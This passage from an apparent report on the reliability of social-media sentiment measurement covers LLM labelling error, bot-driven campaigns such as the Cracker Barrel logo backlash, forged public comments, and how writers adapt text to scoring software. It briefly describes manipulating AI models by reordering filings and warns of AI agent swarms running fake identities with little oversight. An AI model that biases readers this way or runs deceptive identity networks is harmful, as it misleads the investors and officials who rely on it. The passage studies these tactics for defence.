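Human labels helped more. With only 100 of them and no machine labels, the rate of false differences fell to about 10%. With 1,000, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a language model. Statistical corrections also cut false differences, but they missed many more real ones, raising the miss rate by up to 60 percentage points. The corrections look worse here than in the table of hand labels, partly because detecting a difference between two groups takes more data than estimating one percentage.

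The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5, on tasks from 14 political science studies. On the clearer tasks, three trained political scientists agreed with each other at 0.61, corrected for chance, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. The models' labels differed mostly on texts that the people also labeled differently.

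Much apparent model error may therefore be ambiguity. Ambiguity can't fully explain the results of Baumann and colleagues, who removed texts on which human labellers disagreed, although many of their tasks had only one human label per text. Even a model that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other can lean toward one label on ambiguous posts, which is enough to shift a percentage.

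A simple safeguard is to choose the model and prompt before seeing any results, and then report what several other reasonable choices would have given. Clearer instructions also help. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task, agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also improved, though two weaker ones got worse.

Some posts stay ambiguous under any labelling rules, but corrections based on a hand-labelled sample treat the human label as correct. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range for those posts, like the one for the unclear posts in the inflation study. Disagreement between models helps to find the ambiguous posts, and people check a random sample to see how well this works. A range from 26% to 36% is precise enough for a company that wants to know whether most posts are hostile, but too wide to detect a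 three-point change.

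## Fake accounts and coordinated campaigns

A sentiment index can be wrong even if its classifier makes no mistakes, because some of the posts may not come from separate people giving their own opinions. An inauthentic account hides who runs it or whether a person runs it at all. The term covers both automated accounts (bots) and accounts that paid staff operate by hand under false identities. Labelling posts by hand doesn't solve this problem, because a careful reader would still mark a fake complaint as negative.

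### How operators manufacture volume

The most direct method is to write new posts, which language models have made easy. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a network of at least 686 X accounts that used language models to reply to real users. The accounts posed as conservatives and targeted Republican candidates in primaries and Democrats in general elections.

Reposting takes even less work. Molly Dwyer of PeakMetrics, a company that sells social media monitoring, says in Marketing Brew's *Will bots end social listening as we know it?* that bots mostly amplify complaints that already exist. In 2025, the Trump administration linked use of the painkiller Tylenol in pregnancy to autism, without evidence. Reposts made up about 93% of the bot activity that PeakMetrics found in the discussion that followed. A repost often carries a real person's words, so readers can't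 tell from the text alone that the account is fake.

Operators can also make many accounts post at once, so that a few complaints look like a sudden wave. This is an easy way to trigger a monitoring tool that alerts staff when negative posts rise quickly.

A campaign can use other people's names to send comments to officials. Takemura recounts in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails about a gas pipeline, then learned that the supposed senders had not written them.

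An organised campaign can be authentic. If a charity asks its members to send a form letter, the thousands of nearly identical messages it produces come from people who agree with them. Those messages are still a poor sample of public opinion.

### What fake posts do to an index

Suppose 2,000 customers each post once about a company, and 500 of the posts, or 25%, are negative. An operator adds 1,000 negative posts from fake accounts. Now 1,500 of 3,000 posts are negative and the index reads 50%, although no customer has changed their mind. In general:

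index = (1 − f) × r + f × k

Here f is the share of all posts that are fake, r is the share of real posts that are negative, and k is the share of fake posts that are negative. In the example, f is 1/3, r is 25%, and k is 100%, so the index is 2/3 × 25% + 1/3 × 100% = 50%.

Fake posts move the index by f × (k − r), where f is the fake share of all posts, and k and r are the negative shares of fake and real posts. Their effect therefore depends on their tone as well as their number. If 25% of both real and fake posts were negative, the index would stay at 25% however many fake posts there were. Knowing that a third of the posts came from bots is therefore not enough to work out how far the index is off. Even if the index didn't change, fake posts could still push a stock up a ranking that rewards volume, such as the one behind the BUZZ fund.

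### The Cracker Barrel logo

Cracker Barrel is a US chain of about 660 country-style restaurants. In 2024, its customer traffic was 16% lower than in 2019, and its new chief executive, Julie Masino, was trying to attract new customers. On 18 August 2025, the company announced a simpler logo in the fourth paragraph of a press release about its autumn menu (Durbin, 2025, *Cracker Barrel’s inconvenient fact*). The new logo had only the company's name, without the old image of a man in overalls leaning on a barrel.

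Critics called the new logo bland or "woke". That week, Masino called the response to the redesign "overwhelmingly positive" in a television interview, according to *Mixed reviews for new Cracker Barrel logo* (McCarthy, 2025). On 21 August, the company's shares fell more than 13%, according to Restaurant Business. On 25 August, the company conceded that it should have introduced the logo better but kept the new design. The next morning, President Trump called the customer response "the ultimate Poll" and urged the company to go back to the old logo, which it had done by that evening. Its shares rose 8% the following day and closed above their price before the announcement.

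PeakMetrics later examined 52,000 posts on X from the first 24 hours. It classed 44.5% of all the posts, and 49% of those calling for a boycott, as likely automated. Of the boycott posts, 70% used identical phrasing, and some accounts repeated the same message 10 to 20 times. Of more than two million posts between 19 August and 5 September, about 24% looked automated. Much of that period came after the reversal, so the 24% figure doesn't describe what the company faced when it made that decision.

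These figures are weaker evidence of a manufactured boycott than they first appear, because the bots added many posts but barely changed the proportion that called for a boycott. Gizmodo puts the number of boycott posts in the first 24 hours at about 1,000, or 1.9% of the sample. Without the likely bots, about 510 of the remaining 28,900 posts, or 1.8%, would be boycott posts. PeakMetrics gives no comparable figures for negative posts in general, so its findings don't show how much the bots would have moved a sentiment index. It also says that human-run activist and meme accounts were among the first to attack the logo, and that bots "did not originate the dissatisfaction".

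A survey suggests that the dissatisfaction went well beyond social media. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,002 US adults on 23 and 24 August, and 76% preferred the old design. Opinions of the new logo were 23% positive, 38% negative and 38% neutral. Twenty-nine percent said the change made them less likely to eat at Cracker Barrel, and 9% said it made them more likely to.

The survey sampled adults in general, of whom only 6% ate there regularly and 32% never did. It also began five days after the announcement, so the backlash, including the fake part, may have influenced some answers. The survey therefore can't show what people would have thought of the logo without the controversy.

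Traffic at Cracker Barrel was down 1% in early August and 8% after the announcement, according to Fortune (2025). Restoring the old logo did not quickly win customers back. *Cracker Barrel CEO steps down nearly a year after logo change* (Durbin, 2026) reports that sales at established restaurants fell 5% that autumn and 7% in the quarter that ended in January 2026. The figures don't separate dislike of the logo from dislike of the restaurant remodels, the political row or the reversal itself. Traffic fell because real people stayed away, though fake posts may have helped persuade some of them.

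The company's reasons for reversing are only partly known. In a results statement, Cracker Barrel (2025) said it had listened to its guests. Fox Business' *Cracker Barrel tight lipped as logo switch incites backlash* reports that a White House aide, Taylor Budowich, described a call in which the company thanked Trump and said it had heard both the president and its customers. Blaze News' *'I feel like I've been fired by America'* reports a later interview in which Masino explained the decision to undo the remodels but not the decision about the logo.

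None of these reports mentions a sentiment score or shows whether Cracker Barrel knew about the bots when it made its decision. Marketing Brew suggests that artificial activity may have partly informed the decision, and the company did not answer its request for comment. Bots may have added to the pressure, but a falling share price, a post by the president and complaints from real customers could have been enough to prompt the decision without them.

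### Fake praise and fake criticism at American Eagle

A month before the logo affair, the clothing company American Eagle launched a jeans campaign with the actress Sydney Sweeney. Critics said its slogan promoted racial superiority. From 23 July to 1 August 2025, 63.7% of posts about the company on TikTok and X were favourable and 29.4% unfavourable, according to PeakMetrics data in Retail Brew's *Most social media posts about American Eagle’s Sydney Sweeney ads are favorable* (2025). PeakMetrics also found that likely bots wrote nearly 44% of the unfavourable posts and about 36% of the favourable ones.

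If both sets of figures describe the same posts, every 1,000 posts break down like this, leaving out 69 neutral ones:

| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 637 | 294 | 68% |
| From likely bots | 229 | 129 | 64% |
| From other accounts | 408 | 165 | 71% |

Bots wrote a larger share of the critical posts than of the favourable ones, but they wrote more favourable posts in total. Removing all bot posts cuts the volume by more than a third but changes the favourable share by only three points, because the fake praise and fake criticism largely cancel out. If American Eagle had removed bots only from among its critics, the favourable share would have risen to 79%. An organization under attack may be tempted to check only its critics, so it should apply the same filter to praise.

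### How companies identify bots, and how often they are wrong

Detection relies mostly on behaviour. Marketing Brew lists simple signs such as a very new account, a username full of numbers and letters, or many posts in a short time. Eskil Grendahl Sivertsen of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment also looks for accounts that are active around the clock and groups that systematically repost one another.

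Each sign of a bot needs a threshold. Sivertsen explains that a limit of 50 messages a day would catch many ordinary people who are very active. A limit of 1,000 would catch fewer of them but miss bots that imitate people.

Sivertsen was commenting on a case in which a detection company had mistaken some real people's accounts for fake ones. In August 2025, the Israeli company Cyabra reported that 269 fake profiles on X were attacking Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, shortly before an election. Faktisk.no's *Israeli AI firm claims fake profiles targeted Norwegian PM* found that at least four of Cyabra's 12 example posts came from real people. Two of these people confirmed that they had written the posts, including one that called Støre a "pathetic little man". Both had usernames ending in a string of digits, one of the supposed signs of a bot.

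The four errors among Cyabra's 12 examples cast doubt on the rest of the 269 profiles, because a company would normally choose examples it was confident about. They can't be used to calculate an overall error rate, since Cyabra selected the examples. Cyabra did not answer Faktisk.no's questions, and Sivertsen says the company's findings can't be verified because its report doesn't include its methods or a definition of a bot.

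In *How Fake Profiles Amplified Cracker Barrel’s $100M Logo Crisis*, Cyabra estimated that 21% of the profiles discussing the logo were fake. Because this is a share of profiles and PeakMetrics counted posts, the two estimates don't confirm or contradict each other. The correction for classification errors also applies to bot detectors, and its result depends heavily on the missing error rates. If Cyabra's software found 80% of fake profiles and wrongly flagged 10% of real ones, the true share would be about 16%, but it would be under 2% if the software wrongly flagged 20% of real ones.

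High estimates are not necessarily wrong. Fortune (2023) put the usual share of posts from apparently fake accounts in the low single digits for a typical online debate, but a political row may attract far more of them. The difficulty is that the companies that publish these estimates also sell the remedy. Cyabra advises brands to consider "partnerships with authenticity detection services", and PeakMetrics warns that traditional monitoring tools are no longer enough. Cyabra also links the fake profiles to a 10.5% fall in Cracker Barrel's share price, but its evidence is that the two happened at the same time. Investors were reacting to the same news as everyone else. (False news reports can also move prices, by a different route.)

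A filter can also distort the index by removing real critics. Suppose all 2,000 posts about the company were real, but its filter wrongly removed 30% of the critics, who post angrily and often, and 5% of everyone else. The index would show the share of critical posts falling from 25% to 20%, and the company would think it had cleaned its data. Before relying on such a filter, an organization should have people check random samples of the accounts it removes and the accounts it keeps.

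### Comments to an air pollution agency

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California. In June 2025, its board considered two rules that would have set rising sales targets for electric furnaces and water heaters and charged manufacturers a fee for each gas appliance they sold. Items on its agenda usually draw fewer than ten comments, but the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. It rejected them 7 to 5.

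A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, which sells advocacy software and advertises its use of AI. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick for the campaign. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of SoCalGas, the local gas utility. He did not answer questions about who paid. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote.

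The agency found several messages that came from one CiviClick email address but appeared to be from different people. Another message thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency itself had written. Staff then contacted 172 of the named senders. Only five replied. Two said they had sent the message, and three knew nothing about it.

The check showed that some messages were probably unauthorised, but not how many. Three of five is 60%, but with so few replies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the people who replied were typical. They may not have been, since someone who discovers a message sent in their name has more reason to reply than someone who remembers sending one. Without any assumption about the 167 people who didn't reply, the forged share of the 172 could be anything from 2% to 99%.

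CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies using AI in this campaign and says the company contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, 20,000 genuine replies would be a response rate of only about 4%, so the number of emails doesn't prove forgery. The agency did not conclude that AI had written the emails, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. The headline of the republished newspaper story is more definite than its text, which says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. CleanTechnica (2026) reported in March that state lawmakers had asked California's attorney general to investigate.

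The published accounts don't mention any software that scored the comments for sentiment. The number of emails was striking enough by itself, and using a classifier to label them all as opposed would only have repeated the campaign's message.

Board members gave other reasons for their votes. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, written at the time, reports concerns about costs to property owners and manufacturers and strain on the electric grid. Janet Nguyen, who voted against the rules, said they would penalise people by making household appliances more expensive. On the day of the vote, the US attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue if the board penalised gas appliances. Klink says almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and Floodlight found that a coalition including SoCalGas had persuaded officials from dozens of cities to oppose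 them. More than 200 people spoke for or against the rules at the meeting.

Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so the emails could have been decisive. But the public record does not show whether any member would have voted differently without them.

### State campaigns and groups of AI-run accounts

Governments have used human workers to fabricate public opinion, and the best-documented case is China. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017), King, Pan and Roberts analysed leaked emails from a district propaganda office in southern China, which contained nearly 44,000 posts that the office had arranged. From these, they estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million posts a year nationwide, though the figure depends heavily on how typical that district was.

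Most of the posts praised the country, the Communist Party or the government, and few argued with critics. They tended to appear in bursts, often when protest was possible. If an operator added 1,000 favourable posts to the 2,000 in the earlier example, the negative share would fall from 25% to 17%, and an analyst might conclude that public anger was fading. Government employees wrote nearly all the leaked posts, so a filter that detects only automation could miss them.

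Language models let one operator run many accounts that don't repeat one another. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder and colleagues warn that groups of AI agents could maintain separate identities, coordinate with little human supervision and adapt their posts to each community. If they do, identical phrasing like that in the Cracker Barrel boycott posts will become a less useful sign of coordination, and detectors will depend more on timing and on links between accounts.

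In Georgia's 2026 race for governor, Cyabra at times classified as many as one in four replies on X as inauthentic, including during debate week, according to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026). Hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another. They attacked both candidates, and Cyabra didn't determine who ran them or why. Cyabra's mistakes in Norway are a reason to treat the one-in-four figure with caution. The coordination also doesn't prove that the accounts used AI, since simple software can make accounts post at the same moment.

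### How well the remedies work

Counting accounts instead of posts is the easiest remedy. If the 1,000 fake posts came from 50 accounts with 20 posts each, the company would have 550 critics among 2,050 accounts, and the index would drop from 50% to 27%, close to the true 25%. Counting accounts would also limit the influence of real people who post constantly, as the AfD's supporters did in 2013. But if the operator used 1,000 accounts with one post each, the index would stay at 50%.

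A 2026 analysis of posts about the singer Chappell Roan shows how much it can matter whether a sentiment measure counts posts or accounts. The research company GUDEA examined 100,030 posts from 54,334 accounts. IBTimes UK's *Is Chappell Roan Victim To 'Bot-Driven Online Attack'?* reports that 4.2% of the accounts were "non-typical", a label widely taken to mean bots, and that they produced more than 23% of the posts. That is about ten posts each, compared with 1.5 for the other accounts. Counting each account once would have reduced their share of the total from more than 23% to 4.2%. As accounts become cheaper to run, operators can get around this method by spreading the same posts over more accounts.

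Analysts can also count reposts separately from original posts. If 93% of the 1,000 fake posts were reposts, as in the Tylenol case, and all the real posts were original, excluding reposts would lower the index to 28%. But real people also repost things they agree with, so excluding reposts discards some genuine opinion.

The agency can verify people who send comments to its inbox. Requiring senders to open a confirmation link before their message is counted would stop a campaign from using someone's real email address without their knowledge, but an operator who supplies both the names and the addresses could still get through. A postcode is less intrusive to ask for but easier to fake. The South Coast agency is considering requiring human verification for every comment.

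Stricter identity checks could reduce the number of fake comments but also discourage some real people from commenting. Planning Magazine notes that people may stay silent if they have to hand over personal data, and that online comments let people with caring duties, disabilities or shift work take part. A California bill introduced in February 2026, SB 1159, would let agencies ignore comments generated by AI. Agencies would still have to recognise such comments, and the bill would not settle what to do about a message that a person wrote in someone else's name.

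Even perfect verification proves only that a real person sent the message, and an organised minority can still outnumber everyone else who sends one. A random survey of customers, already the remedy for missing voices, also protects against fake ones, because someone running fake accounts can't add respondents to it.

The timing of a survey matters. YouGov finished its interviews within a week of the Cracker Barrel announcement, and Restaurant Business reported the results on the day the company reversed. A survey before the launch would have been more useful, because the backlash could not have influenced the answers.

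Cracker Barrel later built a feedback channel that is harder to flood with fake comments. In September 2025, it began letting loyalty programme members comment after each visit, and it links their comments to their purchases, according to Customer Experience Dive. An outsider would have to buy a meal to post a fake complaint. But members account for only a little over a third of the sales the company tracks, and customers who stopped coming because of the logo would have no new visit to comment on.

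## How speakers adapt to being scored

People who expect software to score their words may change them to get a better result, which is called strategic adaptation. These speakers are real people and companies, unlike fake accounts, and often write under their own names. A company may avoid words in a sentiment lexicon, a TikTok user may respell a word that a filter blocks, and a frightened citizen may say nothing.

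### When it pays to change the text

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo et al., 2015) treats scoring as a game with two moves. The scorer publishes a rule, and then the person being scored changes what it measures if they would gain more than they give up. In one example, a school uses the number of books in a child's home to predict academic success. The prediction stops working once parents learn the rule and buy large numbers of books that nobody reads.

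Suppose an investment fund sells the shares of any company whose annual report contains more than 200 words from a published list of negative words. Avoiding the sale is worth $50,000 to a company, and replacing each word costs $2,000 in drafting time and legal risk. A company can profitably replace up to 24 words, for $48,000. Every company with 201 to 224 negative words will edit its report down to 200, and the fund can no longer distinguish these companies from those whose reports had 200 before any editing.

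The fund could respond by lowering the published limit to 176. A company with 200 negative words would replace 24 of them to meet the limit, while a company with 201 would have to replace 25 and would gain nothing by it. The fund would make the right decisions again, but companies with 177 to 200 negative words would have to pay for a result they used to get free. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has a similar example, with a true cut-off of 50 and a published one of 52, and counts this expense as a cost of the rule.

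A stricter limit works only if editing costs every company about the same. A company that can replace words for $1,000 each can start with 225 and still get under 176, while a more cautious company that pays $5,000 a word starts with 186 and fails. The score then partly measures how cheaply a company can edit, and no single limit can correct for that.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to calculate a near-optimal rule for some kinds of cost, including the cost of buying books. They tested their method on spam reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers changed their reviews only a little. Calculating a near-optimal rule is intractable for costs in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that it can be computationally hard to find even a rule that no small change would improve.

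### Company reports written for machines

The best evidence that real writers behave this way comes from the annual and quarterly reports that listed US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied whether companies with more machine readers write differently.

One study estimated machine readership of company filings from the SEC's download records. It counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in one day or was labeled a web crawler in the records. NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary of an early version of the study, reports that machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, and that their share of all downloads rose from 39% to 78%. The hedge fund Renaissance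 Technologies tops the list of machine downloaders. A download doesn't prove that software scored the text, so the count is an upper limit on machine reading.

Companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process, for example by tagging tables properly, which helps everyone who uses the data. Cao and colleagues tested whether companies also adjusted their tone by comparing filings from before and after the Loughran–McDonald finance dictionary was published in 2011. Before then, analysts who counted negative words mostly used a general dictionary from Harvard. Negative words from both lists should have become rarer if companies had simply become more cheerful, but only those on the new list if companies were writing for the new software.

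The results fit the second explanation. After 2011, companies whose machine downloads were one standard deviation higher used fewer of the finance dictionary's negative words, by 0.1 percentage points of all the words in a filing, or one word in every 1,000. Their use of Harvard's negative words did not fall in the same way. The study used about 158,000 filings for this test. A 2022 presentation of it by Cao and colleagues includes one estimate in which the Harvard words became slightly more common, as they would if writers were replacing listed words with unlisted synonyms. Companies whose filings had many machine readers also used fewer of the finance dictionary's words for lawsuits, uncertainty and strong or weak confidence.

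The pattern also fits the idea that writers weigh the benefits against the risks. The effect was stronger in companies that needed outside finance, which gain more from a good score. It was also stronger where the risk of a lawsuit was low, since softening bad news is less dangerous there.

Two further tests used newer kinds of software. Google released BERT, the language model behind FinBERT, in 2018. Cao and colleagues used BERT to label every sentence in about 6,400 filings from 2016 to 2019. After the release, the share of negative sentences fell more in companies whose shareholders included more investment firms that had been hiring AI staff. This test is weaker than the dictionary test because it has far fewer filings and little more than a year of data after the release. Companies also couldn't look up which sentences BERT would mark as negative, as they could with a word list, though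 they could have tried out different drafts.

The other test was of managers' voices. Some investors have used voice analysis software since about 2008, so Cao and colleagues ran a similar program on 43,462 speeches from earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. The speeches came from 3,290 companies between 2010 and 2016. Managers whose companies had more machine readers sounded more positive and, to a lesser degree, more excited, even after allowing for how good the results were. The test could not compare voices before and after investors adopted the software, because some were already using it when the recordings began. The pattern may instead arise because quantitative funds prefer the kind of company that confident managers run.

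### Other explanations for the missing words

Some words became much rarer in filings after 2011. "Correction" fell by 38%, "restatement" by 33% and "declined" by 21%. These declines alone are weak evidence that machines influenced the wording, because the US economy was recovering from the financial crisis and companies had less bad news to report. Comparing companies with many and few machine readers controls for the general recovery.

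The comparison with the Harvard dictionary is less conclusive than it looks, because the finance dictionary contains many words for specific business troubles. If companies popular with quantitative funds really had fewer restatements after 2011, the finance count would fall while the Harvard count stayed level. This is less likely because the gap between the two counts followed the same path in both groups of companies until the finance dictionary came out. The later fall was also concentrated in companies unlikely to be sued, which a real improvement in business wouldn't obviously explain. Adaptation is the better explanation, although the study can't separate writing for software from writing for human analysts who use the same dictionary.

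A company can avoid listed words without hiding anything. Cao and colleagues give the sentence "The concern about a possible delay is unwarranted", which is good news but could be scored as negative by a program that counts words. A company that wrote "We expect to finish on time" instead would improve its score and make it more accurate. The fall in negative words therefore measures adaptation, and some unknown part of that adaptation is honest. A fund that ranks companies by their negative words will still tend to favour the ones that edited most.

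### Writing for language models

Some companies now draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026). It names no such company, so this is weaker evidence than the dictionary study. It does describe how this could work, using a classroom exercise run by Bradford Levy of the University of Chicago. Students try to get a more favourable answer from an AI model by changing only the order of a filing's paragraphs and sections. This can work because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias.

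Companies also want AI models to find their reports. IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?* (2026) describes a study that put more than 2,500 prompts about 20 listed European companies to AI tools. Annual reports published as web pages appeared in ChatGPT's answers three times as often as PDFs, according to USTP, the Austrian university that carried out the study with a Leipzig business school and the reporting consultancy nexxar. Nexxar has an interest in that result. Companies that publish web versions may also differ in other ways, such as how much press coverage they get.

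A more capable model can recover information that rewording leaves in the text. If a company replaces "We terminated 400 employees" with "We aligned our workforce with demand, affecting 400 roles", a lexicon no longer has a negative word to count, but a language model will probably recognise job cuts in both. Language models can also extract news obscured by a document's length. In *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), ChatGPT's summaries of company documents explained the stock market's reaction better than the full documents did.

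Companies may respond to better automated reading by leaving out more information, which readers cannot recover from the text. Bertomeu, in *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, presents a model in which AI reads well but sometimes invents things. Investors then find it harder to tell when a company is withholding something. They also trust what they read a little less, so a company gains less by volunteering slightly good news. Both effects encourage companies to withhold news, and a test around the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave results consistent with the model. Investors can sometimes find the missing information elsewhere. Cao and Chen (2025), in *Harvard Business Review*, point out that AI tools can infer a company's strategy from sources such as job advertisements, which are harder to polish because applicants have to understand them.

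### Coded spellings

Ordinary users mostly adapt to filters, the programs that remove posts or show them to fewer people. On TikTok, people write "unalive" for "kill" and "seggs" for "sex". Chinese internet users adopted the term "river crab", which in Chinese sounds almost like "harmony", to mock censorship that officials defended in the name of a harmonious society. These users are usually trying to get past a moderator, and they make sentiment indexes less accurate as a side effect.

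How much a coded spelling distorts a sentiment index depends on whether the search or the classifier misses it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 posts are negative, and 60 of those 300 use a coded spelling. If the analyst's search terms miss the 60, the measured negative share is 240 of 940, or 26%, instead of the true 30%. If the search finds them but the classifier doesn't recognise them as negative, the measured share is 240 of 1,000, or 24%. If more people adopt the spelling next month, the measured share will fall again even if opinion hasn't changed.

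Simple edits can fool a classifier. Gröndahl and colleagues, in *All You Need Is "Love"* (2018), fooled seven hate speech detectors by adding typing errors, removing spaces or inserting harmless words such as "love". Modern language models can read text with most of these edits and recognize older codes, but they are less likely to recognize a code that became popular last week. People can find new codes by reading a random sample of posts collected without search terms, then add those codes to the search. They have to do this regularly, because users who are avoiding a filter will switch to new codes once it detects the old ones.

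### Silence under surveillance

Someone who fears punishment can also stop writing. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for this kind of effect in *Chilling Effects* (2016), using the traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views of the articles had been rising until June 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views immediately dropped by between 20% and 30%, depending on the calculation, and then trended downward.

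The timing suggests that some people were afraid to be seen reading about terrorism. But Penney had only monthly totals, so nobody can say which readers stayed away or why, and interest in the subject could have faded for other reasons. The Wikipedia figures also cover only reading, which is private. Fear might have a larger effect on posting opinions, which is more exposed.

*How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (Pan and Siegel, 2020) analysed more than 300 million tweets from 2010 to 2017. Well-known Saudis whom the government had imprisoned for what they wrote online criticised it less after their release, but their followers criticised it more, and other prominent critics carried on. An analyst therefore can't assume that a crackdown makes a sentiment index understate discontent. The effect depends on whether the crackdown frightens people more than it angers them, and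 the data contain no tweets from people who had already stopped posting.

### Preference falsification

People under pressure may also say the opposite of what they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) explains how it can hide a widespread opinion even from the people who share it. Each critic sees mostly praise, concludes that few others share their view, and joins in.

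A hypothetical example shows the effect on a sentiment index. In a town of 1,000 people, 600 support the mayor and 400 are opposed. A fifth of each group posts, so there are 120 favourable posts and 80 critical ones, and the index correctly shows 40% negative. Then the police arrest someone over a post. Of the 80 critics who would have posted, 40 say nothing, 20 write praise to be safe and 20 still criticise. The index now has 20 critical posts out of 160, or 12.5%, although no one's opinion of the mayor has changed.

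As with fake posts, hand-labelling wouldn't reveal the problem. The number of posts would partly reveal it, because it fell from 200 to 160 when 40 people went quiet, and an analyst should be suspicious when volume falls and tone suddenly improves. But the 20 people who switched to praise didn't change the count.

Hidden opposition can also surface quickly. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, nine criticise openly, one more would if ten others did, another would if eleven did, and so on. The number of critics can stay at nine for years, but if one extra person speaks out for any reason, each new critic prompts the next. Kuran used this argument to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. A sentiment index would have given little warning, since it measures only what people are already willing to say.

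Surveys can measure private opinion more accurately if they protect respondents. In a list experiment, half the respondents see a few harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same statements plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, but no individual has revealed an opinion on it. Carter, Carter and Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90% of respondents expressed support for the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support between 50% and 70%. Even that may be too high, because some people won't trust the list either. The method also needs a large sample, because the difference between two averages is less precise than an estimate from direct answers.

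### Rules designed to withstand manipulation

Scorers who expect manipulation usually keep the scoring rule secret and update it periodically. Secrecy can help, but the rule may leak, and people can often work it out from the results. Updating can also fail, because people can adapt to each new rule. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) ran a simulation chosen to show how badly updating can perform. It took more than a thousand rounds to come close to the best rule. When each update used only the latest data, the rule swung back and forth without settling.

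Their alternative is to estimate in advance how easily people can change each thing the rule measures. They tested it in Kenya, where lenders often decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. The researchers couldn't lend money, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid 1,557 participants according to what it inferred about them, such as whether they had a high income.

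In some weeks, the app paid for a single action, for example 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent. These payments showed how strongly each behaviour responds to a reward. The model assumes that

change in behaviour = reward per action / cost of changing it

The cost of changing behavior was 0.035 for sending texts and 0.591 for making calls, so the same reward would change texting about 17 times as much as calling. At first, high earners made more calls and sent fewer texts, so a standard rule for guessing income added 0.625 US cents for each call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text. By the formula, that deduction would reduce texting by about 11 texts a week (0.395 / 0.035). The robust rule subtracted only 0.107 cents per text, which would reduce texting by about three a week, and kept most of the weight on calls.

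The table shows the typical error in dollars, averaged over rules for income, intelligence and phone activity.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for manipulation | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Reward offered, rule secret | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Reward offered, rule disclosed | 4.93 | 4.31 |

When participants had no reason to manipulate, the robust rule was about 1% less accurate than the standard rule. Once they knew the rule, the robust rule's error was 13% smaller than the standard rule's. In the newer version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), disclosing the rule reduced accuracy by an estimated 23% for standard rules and 9.3% for robust ones. Both figures are uncertain by several percentage points.

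Keeping the standard rule secret also protected it to some extent. Participants who knew only that the app would reward them for seeming rich tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the reverse of what the rule rewarded, though these estimates are imprecise. Even without manipulation, the rules for income and intelligence predicted poorly, because phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in each. Phone use explained about 76% of the differences in phone activity, which is itself a measure of phone use. The experiment is good evidence that a rule can be more resistant to manipulation, but not that such a rule will be accurate.

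The same approach, applied to company reports, would give little weight to words with easy synonyms and more to things that are hard to change, such as audited figures or answers to unexpected questions. Text is a harder case than phone use because nearly every negative word has an easy substitute, so a robust word list might contain very few words. The rules in Kenya also used at most three behaviours each, while a language model responds to thousands of features of a text, and nobody has measured how hard those features are to change.

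Measuring those costs may not always require paying people to manipulate a score. In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) instead estimated them from a survey with hypothetical questions. They calculated that using the survey would have achieved about four fifths of the full experiment's improvement for the income rule, but none of it for the intelligence rule.

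## How acting on measured opinion changes opinion

Acting on a sentiment index can create some of the opinion it later measures. If a company publicly apologizes after a rise in complaints, some customers will learn of the problem from the apology, and next week's index will include their complaints. This can happen even if every post is sincere and the classifier makes no mistakes.

### Predictions that change the outcome

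Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Perdomo and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for performative prediction in 2020, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the work that followed. The influence can make a prediction more likely or less likely to come true. If a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it.

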